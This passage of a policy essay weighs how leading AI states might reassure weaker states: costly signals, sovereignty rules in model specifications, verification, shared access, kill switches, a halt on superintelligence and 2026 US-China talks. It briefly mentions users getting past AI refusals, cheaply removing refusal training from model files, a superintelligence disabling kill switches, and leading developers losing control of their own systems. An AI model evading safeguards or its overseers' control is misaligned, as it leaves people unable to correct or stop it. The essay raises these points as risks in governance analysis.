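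A state that controls a chokepoint has the least reason to build asymmetric weapons, because it already has leverage and could lose an alliance by arming. A nuclear state with little AI has the deterrent it needs, as long as it keeps its forces secure, and gains little from adding a more dangerous one. Most states with neither a chokepoint nor nuclear weapons can improve their position through AI adoption and diplomacy, but these would protect them very little if their relations with the leader broke down completely. They would also be the least able to finish a weapon before the leader attacked. The claim that states will turn to asymmetric weapons is therefore most plausible for a few isolated governments, some of which might try despite poor odds.

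| Option | State with a chokepoint | Nuclear state with little AI | State with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Strong while the patron needs its products | Possible, but the patron may be its only source of AI | Open to most, though they have little to offer in return |
| Leverage | Strong until the leader finds a replacement | Weak in AI, stronger if it controls energy or trade routes | Mostly limited to threatening to change suppliers |
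| Adoption | Useful, and helps keep its industry competitive | Useful, but sanctions may limit its access to chips | Often the best value, with little protection against a dominant leader |
| Joint prevention | An essential member, and the most exposed to retaliation | Could add military weight if the others trusted it | Adds population and legitimacy but little pressure |
| Sabotage or preventive attack | Would endanger its trade and alliances | Possible, with a risk of nuclear war | Very unlikely to cause a lasting delay |
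| Asymmetric weapon | A poor choice, since it could cost the state its allies | Already has one, and should protect it before adding others | Tempting if the state is isolated, but an attack may come first |

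## Could the leading states remove the incentive?

A leading state could probably weaken other states' incentive to arm, but it would struggle to remove it. Its promises would matter most once no other state could punish it for breaking them, which is also when they would be hardest to believe. Partial reassurance could still be enough. In the invented example from earlier, a state had reason to buy a weapon when it saw a 30% chance that a dominant leader would turn on it, but below about 16% the weapon was no longer worth buying.

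### What makes a promise believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that AI could make the leading state so rich and strong that penalties which look severe today would hardly matter to it. The "type shift" problem is that governments change, both because elections bring in new leaders and because the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

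A costly signal is a step that makes a promise easier to believe, either because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere government would refuse to make or because it makes breaking the promise unattractive. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek and add what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of conquest.

| Kind | When the leader pays | Possible measure | Main weakness |
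|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters may not punish a successful strike on an adversary |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large investment in making AI systems follow published rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for the same research | The leader saves nothing by keeping its promise |
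| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips kept in another country, which can destroy them | Conquest may be worth more than the chips |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Others must check that it has no ordinary weapons in reserve |

A simplified version of their model shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. Suppose a preventive war would leave the leader 10 worse off and an aggressive leader values dominance at 50. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one, so a rival cannot tell which type it faces by seeing the leader accept such a cost.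 Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, can work even if the rival never learns which kind of leader it faces. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader keeps the promise. If the penalty is only 20, it makes the promise, breaks it and gains 30. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which might not matter much to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

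Laws can also help deter an attack, but they need careful wording. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill on war powers that covered combat lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. An attack by machines might involve no soldiers and end within a day, so a bill worded this way might not cover it.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, because the leader would lose something material. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could destroy the chips. An aggressive leader might try to seize the chips as it attacked, but it would have to succeed in both places. Hosting the chips could give a state without an AI supply chain some leverage over the leader, although the leader would presumably prefer a host it could easily influence.

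### Weapons that cannot attack first

A foreclosure guarantee would be the most reassuring measure if it worked. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only after their sensors detect an attack. But the owner might fool the sensors to start a war, or an enemy might fool them to keep the weapons locked. A missile that disables itself over certain countries would be simpler, because it has to detect only its location, not who started the fighting. Either design would reassure other states only if it covered a large part of the leader's arsenal.

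Another proposal would automatically disable some of the leader's assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres, if it struck first. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the disabling would be automatic, a forged signal or a false alarm could leave the leader defenceless. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

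Combining several modest measures could help, because a rival that is unsure of the danger may need only a little reassurance. A state without an AI supply chain cannot expect to catch up on its own, so it needs a promise from the leading states that lasts much longer than the one a strong rival needs.

Applying this work to weak states raises another problem. Patell and Guest think restraint is worth considering because it could make a preventive war between the United States and a strong rival less likely. A weak state cannot start such a war, so the United States has much less reason to reassure it. If leading states reassure only the states that can hurt them, weak states have one more reason to want asymmetric weapons.

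### Sovereignty rules for AI systems

A rule built into the leading state's AI systems could cover every state, including weak ones, with little extra effort. AI companies write documents called model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to them respect for other states' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A system that followed the rule would refuse to help conquer another country.

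In the modest version of this proposal, the rule against helping with conquest is mainly a signal of the leading state's intentions. Officials could get round it, but the government could audit any AI system that no longer had the rule and require a public process for changing the rule. Other states would then have some warning if the leading state's intentions changed. In the ambitious version, the rule would guarantee that no American AI system would ever help with conquest.

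Forethought's proposal for middle powers is similar to the ambitious version. It wants them to demand a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. The leader could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. On an optimistic view, the United States would lose only an option it does not want, and in return other countries would cooperate with it and leave its data centres alone.

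Forethought also gives the pessimistic view, that the rule would bind the United States only if the country could not escape it by retraining the system, building another, changing the law or bombing the data centres. That would mean handing permanent military and political power to an AI, which Americans might reasonably find insane. Forethought expects any real handover to be gradual, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to reverse it. It advises middle powers to start now by demanding to see the rules for the powerful AI systems the US government uses, because middle powers will lose leverage as the leader pulls ahead.

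Patell and Guest raise the safety objection that a rule nobody can remove would make it harder to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be faulty. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in a much worse rule.

Even a permanent rule against conquest would not cover every kind of coercion. A leading state could cut off a country's access to AI or demand one concession at a time, and the system might not treat any single step as a violation. Whoever wrote the rule would have to decide where hard bargaining ends and coercion begins.

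### How could an outsider verify the rule?

Reading a published rule is easy. To rely on it, an outside government would also need evidence that:

1. The system follows the rule even when a skilled user tries to get round it.
2. Nobody has altered the system since the last test.
3. The leader has no secret system without the rule.
4. The system will not help build a successor without it.
5. The leader cannot conquer other states with weapons that the AI has already helped to invent.

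Patell and Guest think most of this would be very hard. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. The leader would also want to hide technical details that could help its rivals catch up. Forethought compares verifying the strongest version of the rule to predicting "who would win this civil war", with people and other AI systems on one side and the AI that follows the rule on the other.

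Partial verification could still help. Suppose the rule removes the danger only if all five claims are true, and the claims are independent. An outside state that is 80% confident of each claim is 33% confident of all five. In the invented example, this would reduce the chance of the leader using its advantage against that state from 30% to about 20%, which is still high enough for the state to arm. With 90% confidence in each claim, the chance would fall to about 12%, which is low enough to stop it from arming. Because all five claims must be true, a single weak point would undermine an otherwise good system of inspection.

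Most states outside the AI supply chain lack the experts to do any of this, so they would have to rely on an international inspectorate or on the leader's main rival, which might have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what it found.

### Sharing access to AI

Shared access to advanced AI would narrow the leading state's advantage and give other states more to lose by provoking it. Forethought thinks middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. Middle powers could build secure data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in the companies. If the United States refused, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

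A leader with superintelligence might abandon the deal once it no longer needed foreign chips. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States withdrew access. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group. Such a switch is an asymmetric weapon that the leader has accepted. Using it would kill far fewer people than attacking cities, but a fault could destroy data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. A superintelligence might also find a way to disable it.

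A poor state with no chips to offer could not demand such terms. It would depend on the leader's generosity or on competition between the superpowers, which has already produced some offers. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi has promised developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These offers could give poorer states a real alternative to American suppliers, but not control over any leading system.

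Sharing also carries a risk, because a state that wants weapons could get expertise from capable AI. The leader could reduce that risk by sharing what its AI produces, such as medicines, crop varieties and software fixes, rather than unrestricted access to the AI. This would make recipients better off but leave them just as dependent on the leader.

### Security guarantees

A security guarantee protects a state against the leading state only if the guarantor is another power that can still hurt it. Reliable allies have often made nuclear weapons unnecessary, and they could do the same here as long as the United States and China both kept secure nuclear forces. If one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage, no other power could offer a credible guarantee against it.

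Guarantees can also alarm the states they do not cover, because a promise to defend one country can be used as a reason to attack another. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defending another country, and that a state with powerful AI could justify conquest in the same way.

### A decision not to build superintelligence

No state would have to trust another with superintelligence if nobody built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China should both prefer that outcome if they accept the usual case for racing. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but they offer three reasons why anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be disastrous.

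The race could cause a war, since a rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy has reason to attack first. A state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not foresee that outcome, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold back from attacking because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the state could not be confident of winning.

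The winner could also lose control of what it built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could threaten its creator too. Superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control, and a race would leave less time to prepare.

Even if people controlled the system, it would give a few of them enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive this, particularly if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

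They conclude that the two superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 6, racing together 3, and holding back while the other races 0. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 43% likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 12, each would do better to race whatever the other did, and they would face a prisoner's dilemma instead. The argument therefore depends on the three dangers being large enough to make victory worse than mutual restraint. A government confident of controlling its AI, or one that thought its rival too cautious to attack, could accept both assumptions and still race.

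Verification might be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. In December 2024, they wrote that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026, the companies closest to building superintelligence sell earlier versions of it to millions of customers, and they use the same chips to build it and to serve those customers. Inspectors could still count chips and limit the largest training runs, but they would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary product.

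*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, suggests building the means to stop dangerous AI work before governments agree to stop it. This "Off Switch" would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and restrict such work, and could later support a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high if the United States races for dominance. These ratings are their own judgements, made from the view that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction by default. A government that considers extinction unlikely might still want the Off Switch as a precaution.

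Such an agreement would not reassure every weak state. AI far less capable than superintelligence might be enough for a superpower to defeat a country with no nuclear weapons. Such countries might also fear that the United States and China would use their agreement to run the world together. The agreement would be safer for them if it gave them a role in the inspections and limited military AI as well as superintelligence.

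### Making weapons harder to get

A leading state can also try to stop other states from getting weapons. It can restrict materials and equipment, screen orders for synthetic genetic material, invest in detection, and keep AI companies from helping with weapons research. These measures are worth having against terrorists, since no promise of restraint would reassure them, but they may backfire against governments if the leading state relies on them alone.

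In the earlier example, the state's weapon was worth $120 billion to it and cost $62 billion, including $22 billion for the programme itself. If new controls double the price of the programme, the total cost rises to $84 billion. But if the state also takes the controls as a sign of hostility and raises its estimate of the chance that the leader will turn on it from 30% to 40%, the weapon becomes worth $160 billion, and the net benefit of arming grows from $58 billion to $76 billion. The controls would reduce the incentive only if they raised that estimate by less than 5.5 percentage points.

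A frightened government has good reason to see controls as a step toward domination, because a leading state that planned to dominate others would also watch them closely, restrict their chips and try to keep them from getting anything that could hurt it. If controls are about to become stricter, the frightened government may hurry to finish a weapon first. It may also choose one that is easier to hide but harder to control, such as a biological weapon.

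Controls are less threatening when they apply to everyone and bring benefits. Every state gains from screening orders for genetic material if it also gets better disease surveillance and access to vaccines. Inspections would be easier to accept if the leading state opened some of its own laboratories and data centres. Defences that protect only the leading state would worry other states more, because that state could then expect less harm from retaliation.

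### What governments did in 2026

American leaders spent much of 2026 describing AI as a contest. In November President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general, so he may not have meant superintelligence in the usual sense. He ranked the United States first and China second, and suggested that nobody else was close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", partly to defend itself against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Neither man threatened other states, and winning may have meant mainly commercial success, but their remarks would do little to reassure a government worried about American dominance.

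In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical official statements from the two countries. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

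Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel might cover an AI agent that broke into the other country's networks, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to mention. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

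Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

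Trump and Xi's agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans could make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit what people may order AI to do. A leader could use AI to conquer another country without breaking the agreement. Competition also continued that same week, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

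None of the reported terms from September or November commits either government to respect the sovereignty of third countries, share leading AI with them or let them inspect anything. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was committed to stability and prosperity in the Asia-Pacific but opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Xi's offers to developing countries cover access to AI but not limits on how China would use a military lead.

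Trump and Xi next plan to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which several middle powers will also attend. A joint public promise there to respect other states' sovereignty would constrain both governments slightly, because breaking it would damage their reputations. Patell and Guest doubt that the risk to their reputations alone would make such a promise believable. But the promise could give third countries a specific commitment to ask both governments to write into law and into the rules for their AI systems.
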